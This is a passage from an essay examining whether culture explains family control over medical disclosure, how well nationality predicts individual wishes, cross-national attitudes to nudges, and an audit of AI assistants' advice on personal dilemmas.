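Legislators in China, South Korea and Taiwan have given relatives quite different powers, although Fan describes family-determination as an East Asian principle. Taiwan's rule on information is closer to Beauchamp's position than to Fan's. Hospital practice can lag behind the law, however, and a patient in Taipei may still learn less than the law entitles her to know.

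### Weighing the rival explanations

Better treatment seems to explain why some patients are told their diagnosis before others. Doctors in Kanazawa began by telling patients with early-stage cancers, and among the 1998 patients at Horikawa's hospital, those who had surgery or chemotherapy were more likely to know their diagnosis. *Current status of and barriers to the treatment of advanced-stage liver cancer*, a survey of Chinese doctors, found that 60 per cent thought liver cancer patients should know their true condition. Doctors who were satisfied with the results of treatment were more likely to hold this view. It is easier to tell patients what disease they have when treatment is available, and it is hard to give them chemotherapy without any explanation.

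Italy is a difficult case for this theory. A 1991 study described in *In the Literature* (1999) covered 1,171 patients with operable breast cancer, some of whom could have chosen a smaller operation instead of losing the breast. Only 47 per cent said that anyone had told them they had cancer. Treatment was available and the patients had a real decision to make, but many doctors still withheld the diagnosis. The figure is also evidence against the view that such secrecy is particularly Asian.

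Payment also fails to explain secrecy in Italy, where a national health service had existed since 1978. Japan achieved universal health insurance in 1961, but doctors there kept hiding cancer diagnoses for another three decades. Relatives who pay can influence a doctor, as in Jiangsu, but secrecy was common where they paid much less. Governments can use payment to encourage patient involvement. According to *International reflections on caring for people with advanced dementia*, Japan now ties some long-term care payments to a decision process that includes the patient.

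Lack of time is a weaker explanation. Oncologists in Riyadh whom Aljubran cites listed it among the reasons doctors avoid telling patients, along with not knowing what to say and not wanting to cope with the patient's distress. But while lack of time could make a doctor put off a difficult conversation with a patient, it doesn't explain why he would spend just as long telling the relatives and then have to keep avoiding the patient's questions.

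Fear of liability can push doctors toward telling patients or telling relatives, depending on whom they expect to complain. American courts let patients sue doctors who did not tell them about risks, while some doctors in Xu and Yuan's study told relatives to protect themselves. Hospices in Taiwan that required every relative's agreement had a similar fear. This explanation fits Japan poorly, because disclosure rose sharply there after years in which courts had mostly let doctors stay silent.

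Statutes have had mixed effects on practice. The Chinese rules on signatures probably helped make relatives' consent routine, yet most of the young doctors in Xu and Yuan's survey said they would conceal an illness from the patient, even though the Physicians Law puts the patient first. But they answered soon after the law took effect, and its exception is vague enough to allow concealment, so a clearer law might change practice more.

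The American and Japanese reversals happened too quickly to have come from a culture that changes only from one generation to the next. But culture can still affect a practice that changes quickly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in 1978 with a model in which each person acts once enough others have. In a ward of ten doctors, for example, one might disclose regardless of what her colleagues do, another once one colleague does, another once two do, and so on up to nine. Soon all ten would disclose. But if the doctor who was waiting for one colleague waited for two instead, only the first doctor would disclose. The ward would look firmly attached to secrecy, although nine of the ten doctors would be exactly as willing to disclose as before.

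Culture can influence how long each doctor waits to change practice, and a court ruling or a respected senior colleague can start the shift. Chinese hospitals may be close to such a shift, because many of the staff surveyed in Nanjing favoured telling patients directly but still left the decision to families. If so, practice there could change quickly with little change in people's beliefs.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain without culture. Xu and Yuan asked the doctors in their study about both younger adults and competent patients aged 60 or over. For a younger adult, 26 per cent would either inform the relatives even if the patient objected or tell the relatives first and leave them to inform the patient. For an older patient, 57 per cent would do one of these with the patient's children. Chinese law on consent makes no distinction at age 60, and doctors have no obvious reason to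 fear lawsuits more when the patient is older. Ideas about what grown children owe their parents, and about how much an old person can bear, explain the difference better.

Families in Japan also remained involved as doctors told more patients their diagnoses. In the survey by Gabbay and colleagues, 95 per cent of Japanese medical residents favoured including the family when disclosing a diagnosis of metastatic stomach cancer, compared with 45 per cent of American residents.

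## How well a culture predicts what one person wants

Culture may explain part of the difference between Japanese and American hospitals, but a doctor treating one patient needs to know how well nationality predicts what that patient wants. Psychologists have studied a general form of this problem since 1980, mostly with the individualism–collectivism scale. Many of the differences they have found between countries are small and don't follow a simple East–West divide. Groups can differ much more on narrower questions about illness, but still not enough for a doctor to know what a patient wants without asking.

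### How researchers measure individualism

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede made the individualism scale famous in 1980. He used employees' answers to a job-satisfaction questionnaire at one multinational company in 39 countries, and scored each country by how much its workers valued personal time and choice over job security and training. He treated collectivism as the low end of the scale.

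Hofstede warned that a country's score could not explain how any individual behaves. He also thought the scores reflected the economic conditions of the 1970s. The Japanese workers in his data had already become more individualistic between the first and second sets.

Many later researchers ignored him. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, reviewed 170 studies that used the two ideas to explain how people think, feel or treat each other. Only 87 had measured either one. Researchers often relied instead on a difference Hofstede had found between two countries, assuming that it still held, for everyone and in every part of life.

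Researchers can instead measure individuals, usually by having them rate statements such as "Before making a decision, I always consult with others." Oyserman and colleagues counted 27 distinct scales of this kind. Most of the individualism scales covered personal independence, and most of the collectivism scales covered duty to one's group. Researchers disagreed about whether closeness to one's family was the core of collectivism, one part of it or something separate.

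Oyserman and colleagues found 15 themes in these scales, none of which concerns who should hear bad news or consent to an operation. The closest theme is consulting others, but a woman who always consults her children may still insist on making the final decision.

### Against a line between East and West

Oyserman and colleagues then pooled the studies that compared Americans (and a few Canadians) with people elsewhere. The table gives some of their results in standard deviations. They called a gap below 0.4 small and one above 0.7 large.

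| Country | Less individualistic than Americans by | More collectivistic than Americans by |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| China | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| India | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Germany | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |

The Chinese and Taiwanese were more collectivistic than Americans, as is usually assumed, but South Koreans were about the same and the Japanese were slightly less collectivistic. When Oyserman and colleagues grouped countries by region, Europeans and Asians were more collectivistic than Americans by about the same amount.

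The Japanese result also depended heavily on what the researchers asked. Americans scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on individualism than the Japanese when the scale included statements about being unique, and 0.66 lower when it did not. Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, argued that such differences cast doubt on whether the scales measure anything coherent. In addition, more than 80 per cent of the studies used undergraduates, who may differ less across countries than older people do.

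These collectivism scores suggest a wide gap between Taiwanese patients and European Americans, and almost none between Koreans and European Americans. Yet in the survey by Blackhall and colleagues in Los Angeles, Korean Americans differed most from European Americans on whether to tell a patient her diagnosis. The comparison is loose, because the Korean scores came from students, while the Koreans surveyed were elderly immigrants.

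Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, tested the theory behind many of these comparisons. In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama had argued that Western cultures encourage people to see themselves as separate from others and to act on their own thoughts and goals (an independent self), while other cultures encourage people to see themselves as closely tied to others and to act as the situation requires (an interdependent self). Vignoles and colleagues developed new questions with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then put them to 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They often sampled more than one group in a country, such as Christians and Muslims in the Philippines.

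The surveys found seven separate ways of being independent or interdependent. Self-reliance and self-direction were two of them, so a widow may live on her children's money and still make her own decisions. Some of what Markus and Kitayama had written about North America and East Asia held up. But groups combined the seven in different ways, depending partly on their wealth and religious heritage, and no single contrast could describe them all. Nie had objected on historical grounds to dividing the world into two halves, and these results give his objection statistical support.

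Kitayama and others have defended the original theory by suggesting that questionnaires may be unable to detect these differences, because culture works through habits that people cannot easily report. Vignoles and colleagues object that researchers who blame the measurement whenever a prediction fails have made their theory impossible to refute. Markus and Kitayama also came to describe independence as a property of the setting a person lives in, not of the person, and accepted that people in the same setting may respond to it very differently. That version of the theory may well be right, but it does not justify a doctor in inferring what a patient is like.

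### How much two groups overlap

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who used different surveys, also found that most values varied far more within countries than between them. The main exception was conformity, which includes deference to parents and elders.

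Suppose that two groups differ by half a standard deviation in how family-minded their members are on average, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the more family-minded group scores 0.5 standard deviations higher on average, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that this person is the more family-minded of the two is therefore Φ(0.5/√2), or 64 per cent, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. In more than a third of pairs, the person from the less family-minded group is the more family-minded of the two.

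Group membership explains an even smaller share of the variance. Each group's average lies 0.25 from the overall average, which adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the within-group variance of 1. Membership therefore explains 0.0625 of the total variance of 1.0625, or about 6 per cent.

The same sums work for real gaps:

| Comparison | Gap | Pairs that fit the stereotype | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
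| Americans and Japanese, individualism | 0.25 | 57% | 2% |
| Worked example | 0.50 | 64% | 6% |
| Americans and Chinese, collectivism | 0.66 | 68% | 10% |
| Americans and Taiwanese, collectivism | 1.06 | 77% | 22% |

A doctor usually judges one patient at a time rather than comparing two. If the averages of two groups differ by half a standard deviation, he might guess that every patient from the more family-minded group falls on the family-minded side of the midpoint between those averages. He would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

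Group averages can also mislead through the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that a pattern among countries holds among the people within them. If doctors in more individualistic countries tell more patients their diagnosis, it doesn't follow that the more individualistic patients within one country are more likely to want to know. The individualistic countries might just be richer, and their doctors might have more reason to discuss the disease because they can offer better treatment.

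### Larger gaps on narrower questions

The overlap shrinks when researchers ask about illness directly. In *Ethnicity and Advance Care Directives*, Murphy, Palmer and colleagues (1996) used interviews with the same 800 older people in Los Angeles. They scored each person from 0 to 1 by the share of four statements she accepted, such as that it is best to avoid talking about serious illness or death before they occur. Korean Americans averaged 0.69 (standard deviation 0.31) and European Americans 0.31 (standard deviation 0.33). The gap was about 1.2 standard deviations, larger than any in the tables above.

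By the same formula, the Korean American would be more reluctant in about 80 per cent of pairs. This figure is approximate because a score built from four statements can take only five values, so many pairs would tie. Despite the weak results for collectivism, a doctor can still learn something from a patient's background. A hospital in Los Angeles had good reason to expect that many older Korean Americans would not welcome talk of dying.

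Judging attitudes from behaviour would have been misleading, though. African Americans were the most willing of the four groups to plan ahead, with an average score of 0.19, yet only 2 per cent of them had a written directive, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. Most had never learned what a directive was. Staff who saw so few signed forms could easily have mistaken this lack of knowledge for a cultural dislike of planning for death.

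People with less schooling or lower incomes were also more reluctant to plan ahead. Murphy and colleagues found no difference between men and women or between age bands, although everyone in the study was elderly. For *Factors Influencing the Attitudes of Chinese Cancer Patients and Their Families* (2015), Sun, Wang and colleagues questioned 266 patients in China and a relative of each. Patients' views on disclosure varied with their age, while relatives' views varied with their own sex, occupation and education.

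Whether the respondent was a patient or a relative mattered more than any of these factors. Among the patients, 85 per cent wanted to be informed of their condition, compared with 18 per cent of the relatives. This gap of 67 percentage points, within one country and often within one household, is wider than the 40-point gap between European and Korean Americans on telling a patient her diagnosis.

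### What changes after emigration

Studies of acculturation, the process by which migrants and their descendants adopt the ways of a new country, suggest that some of people's wishes persist after a move abroad and others change. National culture therefore does not seem to fix what a person wants.

For *Acculturation and End-of-Life Decision Making* (2007), Bito, Matsumura and colleagues held 18 focus groups with 122 people: 65 English-speaking Japanese Americans, 29 Japanese-speaking Japanese Americans, and 28 people living in Japan. All three groups disliked the idea of treatment that would keep them alive in very poor health, and preferred to make decisions with their families. The participants in Japan tended to find written directives intrusive, while the Japanese Americans saw them as a way to prevent conflict when relatives felt bound to keep a dying person alive.

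*Comparison of End-of-Life Preferences Between Japanese Elders*, a questionnaire study of older people at senior centres and clubs, found a sharper contrast. Those in the United States preferred to decide for themselves about withholding life-sustaining treatment, while those in Japan preferred to rely on doctors and family. The two results may be compatible, since a woman who wants to discuss everything with her children and then make the final decision herself could tell a focus group that she decides with her family and tick "myself" on a form.

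Acculturation is only a modest predictor of what one person wants. *United States Acculturation and Cancer Patients' End-of-Life Care* followed 171 terminally ill patients and their carers, and scored the carers on a 19-item scale of "Americanization". Patients with more Americanised carers were more likely to want information about their prognosis, but the odds ratio was 1.31 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.72), so there may be almost no effect. The carers' scores did not predict how comfortable patients felt asking doctors questions.

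Researchers also struggle to separate acculturation from age. According to the review *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, Korean Americans who had lived longer in the United States, spoke better English or were younger tended to prefer openness and making their own decisions. But most of the studies had recruited older first-generation immigrants and called them all Korean Americans. In the Los Angeles survey, every Korean American chose to be interviewed in Korean and every Mexican American in Spanish. The survey's percentages therefore describe people who had kept their first language into old age, and doctors should not apply those percentages to these people's grandchildren.

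### Willingly following one's family

According to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, a patient who lets her family decide may still be acting autonomously. In this theory, people act autonomously when they act willingly and endorse what they are doing, and independently when they do not rely on others. This psychological sense of autonomy is narrower than a person's standing to decide about her life. A mother who lets her son decide her treatment depends on him whatever her reason, but she is fully autonomous if she does it because she believes families should work that way, and less autonomous if she does it because he would make her feel guilty.

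Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested the distinction in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003). They described individualistic and collectivistic practices to 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, and asked whether they would follow them because of pressure, to avoid guilt, or because they personally valued them. In all four countries, people who followed practices more willingly reported greater well-being, whichever practices they followed. People also endorsed practices between equals more readily than practices that required deference to rank, which suggests that relatives may be less willing to follow a practice of letting the eldest uncle decide.

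The link between independence and well-being varies between countries. Sánchez-Rodríguez, Vignoles and colleagues (2023) found that self-reliance was associated with higher life satisfaction in poorer countries but lower life satisfaction in richer ones.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from children. Most Americans believe that having choices promotes health and happiness (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008), but on Markus and Kitayama's theory, choosing for oneself should matter less to people with interdependent selves. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) compared Anglo American and Asian American children. According to *To increase engagement, offer less*, the children were aged seven to nine and worked on a puzzle that they had chosen, the experimenter had assigned or their mother had chosen.

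Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and whether an adult or another child chose for them made little difference. Asian American children were most motivated when their mothers chose. In *The Art of Choosing* (2010), Iyengar reports that the Anglo American children solved about two and a half times as many puzzles when they had chosen as when the experimenter had, and that the Asian American children solved about 30 per cent more when they believed their mothers had chosen than when they chose for themselves. In a second study, Iyengar and Lepper found a similar pattern when trusted peers made the choice.

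These results could mean that choice matters less in some cultures, but they are also consistent with self-determination theory, since a child who trusts her mother may willingly adopt her mother's choice as her own. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether the children felt willing or pressured, but the experiment varied only who chose. The Asian American children did worst when the experimenter chose, so they were not indifferent to who decided, and they trusted their mothers more than a stranger.

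The finding about mothers comes from a single experiment on puzzles. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, studied a different question instead of repeating that experiment. In six studies with middle-class Indians and North Americans, they found that the North Americans' choices followed their personal preferences more closely. Doctors who ask patients to choose may therefore not learn what those patients want. An Indian patient who says "my son will decide" may be stating her own preference, or what she thinks a mother ought to say.

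Familists can use Iyengar and Lepper's result to argue that deciding for a relative need not weaken her motivation, as long as she trusts whoever decides. The result gives little support to the son in the hospital, because the children could see the puzzle and knew that someone else had chosen it, whereas his mother doesn't know there is a choice to make.

### Guessing from nationality

A doctor can guess a patient's wishes more reliably when most people in the patient's group agree. The Korean Americans in Los Angeles were almost evenly split on whether patients should be told their diagnosis, so either guess about one of them would be right only about half the time. In mainland China, most patients want to know their diagnosis, so a doctor who assumed this would be right far more often. Nationality is quite a good predictor in that case, but it predicts the opposite of the stereotype that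 Chinese patients prefer not to be told.

A doctor who has to guess what a patient wants should look for surveys in which patients of similar age, illness and schooling answered the same question for themselves, rather than rely on a country's collectivism score.

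## Public attitudes to nudges and government paternalism

People in countries that give families wide authority over patients might also accept more guidance from the state, or the two attitudes might be largely unrelated.

Most of the cross-national evidence on attitudes to government paternalism comes from surveys about nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices while leaving every option open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008). Sunstein and Lucia Reisch, who studies consumer behaviour, have since surveyed opinion on nudges in many countries.

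### Fifteen hypothetical policies

In *Do Europeans like nudges?*, Reisch and Sunstein (2016) presented fifteen policies to about 1,000 people in each of Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary and Italy, and to about 2,000 in the United Kingdom. Respondents saw one policy per screen and could only approve or disapprove. The policies ranged from a campaign giving parents information about healthier food to a tax return that assumes the taxpayer wants to give 50 euros to the Red Cross unless she says otherwise.

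Two of the fifteen policies are not really nudges. One would require cinemas to show subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating, too brief for viewers to notice. The other would stop canteens in schools and government offices from serving meat one day a week, so a diner who wanted meat would have to eat elsewhere.

The table gives the percentage who approved of seven of the policies.

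| Policy | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie labels in chain restaurants | 86 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 63 |
| Health messages in cinemas | 77 | 67 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 35 |
| Subliminal health advertisements in cinemas | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 |
| Green electricity, with an opt-out | 74 | 65 | 57 | 67 | 65 | 55 |
| Carbon charge on air tickets, with an opt-out | 40 | 46 | 34 | 43 | 18 | 35 |
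| Red Cross donation, with an opt-out | 48 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 37 | 14 |
| Weekly meat-free day in public canteens | 72 | 52 | 62 | 55 | 46 | 30 |

Reisch and Sunstein describe this as broad support for twelve of the policies and broad opposition to three: the carbon charge, the donation and the subliminal advertisements. But a small majority of Italians approved of the subliminal advertisements, and most Danes and Hungarians rejected the meat-free day and even the ordinary cinema messages.

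### What people object to

The two cinema policies have the same aim and audience and differ mainly in whether the messages are open or hidden, so comparing them shows how much people object to hidden messages. Approval of the hidden version was 18 to 26 percentage points lower in Italy, the UK, France and Germany, 10 points lower in Denmark and only 3 points lower in Hungary. Most Hungarians already disliked the open messages, so hiding them made little difference.

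Charging people money had a larger effect on approval. Green electricity and the carbon charge both serve the environment and let people opt out, but the carbon charge adds about 10 euros to an air ticket, and its approval was 19 to 47 points lower. Part of this gap may come from the wording, since the question about green electricity did not mention a price.

People cared much less about whether the government compelled companies. Encouraging electricity suppliers to enrol customers in green energy was at most 8 points more popular than requiring them to, and in the UK there was no difference.

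An opt-out was not enough to make a policy popular. In all six countries, more people approved of the meat-free day than of the Red Cross donation, although only the donation had an opt-out. Reisch and Sunstein conclude that people mostly judge a nudge by its aim, approving if they think it is legitimate and fits most people's interests or values.

Five of the fifteen policies are not paternalistic, because they are meant to help somebody else. These are the carbon charge, the donation, the two versions of the electricity policy, and a requirement that people applying for a driving licence say whether they want to be organ donors. An average over all fifteen therefore mixes attitudes to paternalism with attitudes to charity and the environment.

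Danes and Hungarians stood out mainly in their reluctance to let the state steer them for their own good. Six of the policies aim mainly at the health of the person being steered: calorie labels, traffic-light labels on food, salt warnings, prominent displays of healthy food, open cinema messages and checkouts without sweets. Average approval of these six was 54 per cent in Denmark and 58 per cent in Hungary, but between 72 and 80 per cent in the other four countries. For the five policies that help others, average approval was 46 per cent in Denmark and 49 per cent in Hungary, and the Hungarian figure was about the same as in France and Germany.

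### Japan and its neighbours

Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, put the same policies to about 1,000 people in each of eight more countries in late 2016: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. They tentatively expected the Chinese and the Russians to approve of nearly everything, because people used to authoritarian rule might rarely object to government policy or might be afraid to. The Chinese did, but the Russians answered much like people in Western democracies. South Koreans were almost as enthusiastic as the Chinese, which the researchers had not expected.

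Japan had the lowest approval of the eight countries on 13 of the 15 policies. The exceptions were the carbon charge, which was less popular in Russia, and the donation, which was less popular in Canada. Only 47 per cent of Japanese respondents wanted the law to make large grocery stores display their healthiest food prominently, compared with 85 per cent of French respondents a year earlier.

Sunstein and colleagues used these and the European results to sort countries into three groups. In "principled pro-nudge nations", which include most Western democracies, strong majorities approve of nudges that suit most people's interests and have a legitimate purpose. This group also includes Brazil, Russia and South Africa, with some qualifications. China and South Korea are "overwhelmingly pro-nudge", and majorities there accepted even the carbon charge and the donation. Denmark, Hungary and Japan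 are "cautiously pro-nudge", and smaller majorities there support most nudges.

Miłaszewicz (2025), in *Trust in Government as a Factor Influencing Acceptance of Behavioural Public Policy*, combined surveys conducted in 18 countries between 2015 and 2020. She left out the subliminal advertisements and the meat-free day, and compared each country's average approval of the other 13 policies with the share of its people who said in the World Values Survey that they trusted their government. The table shows 12 of the countries.

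| Country | Average approval of 13 nudges | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.4% | 94.6% |
| Brazil | 81.5% | 22.5% |
| South Korea | 78.2% | 51.3% |
| Russia | 75.8% | 53.0% |
| Italy | 72.5% | 29.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71.3% | 33.4% |
| Germany | 64.4% | 38.6% |
| United States | 60.5% | 23.8% |
| Japan | 59.8% | 39.9% |
| Hungary | 57.9% | 37.6% |
| Sweden | 57.4% | 50.7% |
| Denmark | 55.2% | 39.1% |

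These figures make the three groups look less distinct. Brazilians approved of more nudges than South Koreans did, and Miłaszewicz moves Brazil, Russia and South Africa into the enthusiastic group. Japan ranks fourth from the bottom of the 18 countries but is less than one point behind the United States, which Sunstein and Reisch place among the principled supporters.

Nationality is also a weak predictor of a person's views on nudges. In the eight-country survey, differences between countries accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in approval of information campaigns and 12 per cent of the variation in approval of defaults. The rest was disagreement among people in the same country. Most of the cultural values that psychologists have measured also vary mainly within countries.

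Age, income and similar characteristics explain little of that disagreement. Loibl, Sunstein and colleagues, in *Which Europeans like nudges?*, found that these characteristics accounted for only 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the UK. Richer people tended to approve of more nudges in Italy and the UK but fewer in Denmark.

### Trust in institutions

Sunstein and Reisch suspected that people accept nudges when they trust whoever is nudging them. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser tested this in *Trusting Nudges?* (2019), using surveys from 2017 and 2018 in Denmark, Germany, South Korea, the United States and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They asked respondents how much they trusted ten institutions, including the police, the courts, the government and universities, and added up the answers to give a score from 10 to 70.

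People approved of 0.33 percentage points more of the policies for each extra point of trust, after adjustment for age, income, politics and many other characteristics. Someone with the highest possible score would approve of about 20 percentage points more than someone with the lowest (60 × 0.33), or three more of the fifteen policies. The difference was larger for some policies. The predicted chance that someone would approve of the government encouraging green electricity by default rose from about 55 per cent at the lowest level of trust to almost 95 per cent at the highest.

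Concern about the environment had a similar effect, which supports the view that people judge nudges partly by their aims. People who ate meat more often were less keen on the meat-free day, and smokers were less keen on campaigns against smoking. Trust in other people in general made no clear difference.

However, trust does not explain why countries differ. The share of policies approved was about 14 percentage points higher among South Koreans, and about 7 points lower among Danes, than among Americans with the same level of trust and other characteristics.

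Miłaszewicz found no simple relationship between countries either. Brazilians hardly trust their government but like nudges, and Swedes are the other way round. For the 17 countries with figures for both, the correlation between trust and approval is 0.35 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), but without China it is −0.11. The World Values Survey question concerned only the government, and people may think better of their courts and universities. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that the Japanese are cautious about nudges because they distrust their government. About 40 per cent of them trust it, a larger share than in Italy or the UK, where nudges are more popular.

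### Bans, taxes and mandates

Nudges are the mildest form of state paternalism, so people who accept a calorie label may still reject a tax on sugar or a ban on smoking. Based on Sunstein's earlier research, he and his colleagues think support for bans and mandates is likely to be significantly lower than support for nudges. Miłaszewicz cites a 2020 article by Schmidt and Engelen for the similar view that people generally accept nudges more readily than taxes and fines.

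Majorities still supported the one real prohibition among the fifteen policies, the meat-free day, in four of the six European countries and in every country of the later survey except Japan. The prohibition is very small, affecting one meal a week in a public canteen, and it is partly meant to protect the climate. Its popularity therefore shows that people do not reject every restriction on principle, but it is poor evidence of what they think about compulsory helmets, for instance.

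National differences may be larger for restrictive policies. Loibl and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Diepeveen and others, which found that people in more authoritarian countries were more likely to approve of restrictions on smoking, drinking and unhealthy food. Experience of stronger measures may explain some of the differences. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that nudges may seem unobjectionable to Chinese people who have lived under the one-child policy. But experience can also reduce support, and Reisch and Sunstein wonder whether Denmark's controversial tax on saturated fat contributed to the low approval there.

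### How far to believe the answers

Some respondents may approve of every policy in a survey, especially when "approve" is the first of two answers. Their share can't exceed the approval rate of the least popular policy in their country. Only 14 per cent of Danish respondents approved of the Red Cross donation, so at most 14 per cent can have approved of everything. The limit is 25 per cent in the UK and 40 per cent in Italy, where the carbon charge was the least popular policy.

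This check doesn't help with the countries where approval was highest. In China and South Korea, majorities approved of all 13 policies in Miłaszewicz's comparison, so half or more of the respondents could have been approving of everything they were asked about. Some of the difference between South Korea and Japan might therefore come from how people answer surveys rather than what they think of the state. A tendency to agree with survey questions could also inflate the link between trust and approval, because people who have it may report both.

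Chinese respondents also had reason to be careful in their answers, since people who know that the government monitors the internet may not believe the researchers' promise of anonymity. Sunstein and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the Chinese results reflect trust, enthusiasm for the policies, long experience of government power or "preference falsification", the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's views under social pressure. The same caution may also have affected the answers of the 94.6 per cent who said they trusted the government.

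Fear is a less plausible explanation in South Korea. During the survey, crowds were protesting against President Park Geun-hye over alleged corruption, yet respondents approved of nearly every policy the researchers attributed to the government. When Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser repeated the questions in early 2018, after a change of government, approval was much the same. It had also changed little in Denmark and Germany, so the surveys measure something fairly stable.

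Public support for nudges may be less stable once people know who is behind a policy. The survey described each policy in a sentence or two, without naming a minister or party or estimating the policy's cost or effects. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, whose work Reisch and Sunstein describe, found that people's general opinion of nudging could change greatly when they learned which leaders or parties had supported particular nudges. In an experiment by Osman and colleagues, people trusted nudges more when scientists proposed them than when a government working group did.

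According to Sunstein and colleagues, Davidai and Shafir found that people comparing policies side by side preferred policies that educate over ones that work without much thought, such as defaults. Support for the two kinds was about equal among people who saw only one, and these people accepted defaults more readily when told that defaults were especially effective. The percentages in these surveys are therefore best read as first reactions, which a campaign for or against a policy could change.

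In China, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, the samples were also better educated than the general population, because the researchers could not find enough people with little schooling to answer online. They gave extra weight to those they did find, but less educated people who answer online surveys may think differently from those who don't.

### Family authority and state steering

People in countries where relatives have more say in personal decisions do not always accept more guidance from the state. Families in Japan have more say than families in the UK over what a patient is told, yet average approval of the 13 nudges was 60 per cent in Japan and 71 per cent in the UK. Japan therefore does not fit the explanation that people in some countries are simply more deferential than people in others.

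In China, by contrast, relatives often decide what a patient is told, and approval of nudges is the highest of all. We therefore cannot infer how a country's people regard state paternalism from how much authority families have there.

The individualism–collectivism scale does not explain the differences between countries any better. South Koreans score about the same as Americans on collectivism, but the share of nudges they approved of was 18 percentage points higher. Within a country, a person's outlook may matter more. Reisch and Sunstein cite American research in which people with individualistic personalities were more likely to reject nudges.

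People might accept authority from their family but not from the government because they trust their relatives more than they trust officials. In NIRA (2023), a report by a Japanese research institute, more than 70 per cent of respondents said they trusted their family, compared with the 40 per cent who told the World Values Survey that they trusted the government. This gap cannot explain why Japan is unusual, though, because people in most countries probably trust their families more than their governments.

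Familism can even be a reason to resist the state, because Fan counts the state among the outsiders who should not control a family's decisions. A family that expects to decide a mother's treatment itself might also think that what it eats is its own business. Another family with the same values might welcome salt warnings because they make it easier to look after the mother.

These comparisons use national averages, and the data on paternalism by families and by the state come from different people. Attitudes to the two could be linked among individuals even if they are not linked between countries, just as trust predicts approval within countries but not between them. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about both, for example whether a son may withhold a diagnosis from his mother and whether the government may keep sweets away from the checkout.

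## Whether AI assistants favour individual choice

People now also take advice about careers, marriages and medical treatment from AI assistants. Researchers have audited these assistants by putting the same questions to several models, and on personal dilemmas the answers mostly favoured the user's own choice. It is much less clear whether this advice conflicts with what people in particular countries want, because the audit that made the boldest claims about this relied on the wrong survey questions.

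### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, uses ten dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, a student hates a degree that their parents borrowed money to pay for. In another, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. None of the dilemmas involves hiding a diagnosis, but two concern health. In one of these, a user has severe anxiety, but their family think therapy would bring shame. In the other, a patient doubts a prescribed treatment, but their family consider it improper to question a doctor.

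Jeripity Venkata put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in early 2026. For nine of the ten countries, the models received each dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. With 28 versions of each of the ten dilemmas, the three models gave 840 answers in total.

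Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average was about 3.8. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer for autonomy, and the averages were 4.64 for GPT-5.4, 4.62 for Claude and 4.37 for Gemini.

### The wrong survey questions

Jeripity Venkata checked whether the advice matched local values by comparing each score with answers from the same country in the World Values Survey, converted to the same five-point scale. The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on average, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. In Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata took as a sign that the models reflect an outdated stereotype of the Japanese.

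Most of the survey questions behind these figures do not measure what the audit's labels describe. The table shows those labels beside the wording in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Item | Label in the audit | What the survey asks about | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving the degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
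| Q75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | The wife's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | The importance of religion in life | Therapy, missing a religious event for work |

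Only the last item matches. The audit's own figures suggest that the codes are not typing errors. On Q71, China has the lowest score of the ten countries, while Mexico and Brazil have the highest, as one would expect if a high score meant distrust of the government, since nearly all Chinese respondents say they trust theirs and few Brazilians do.

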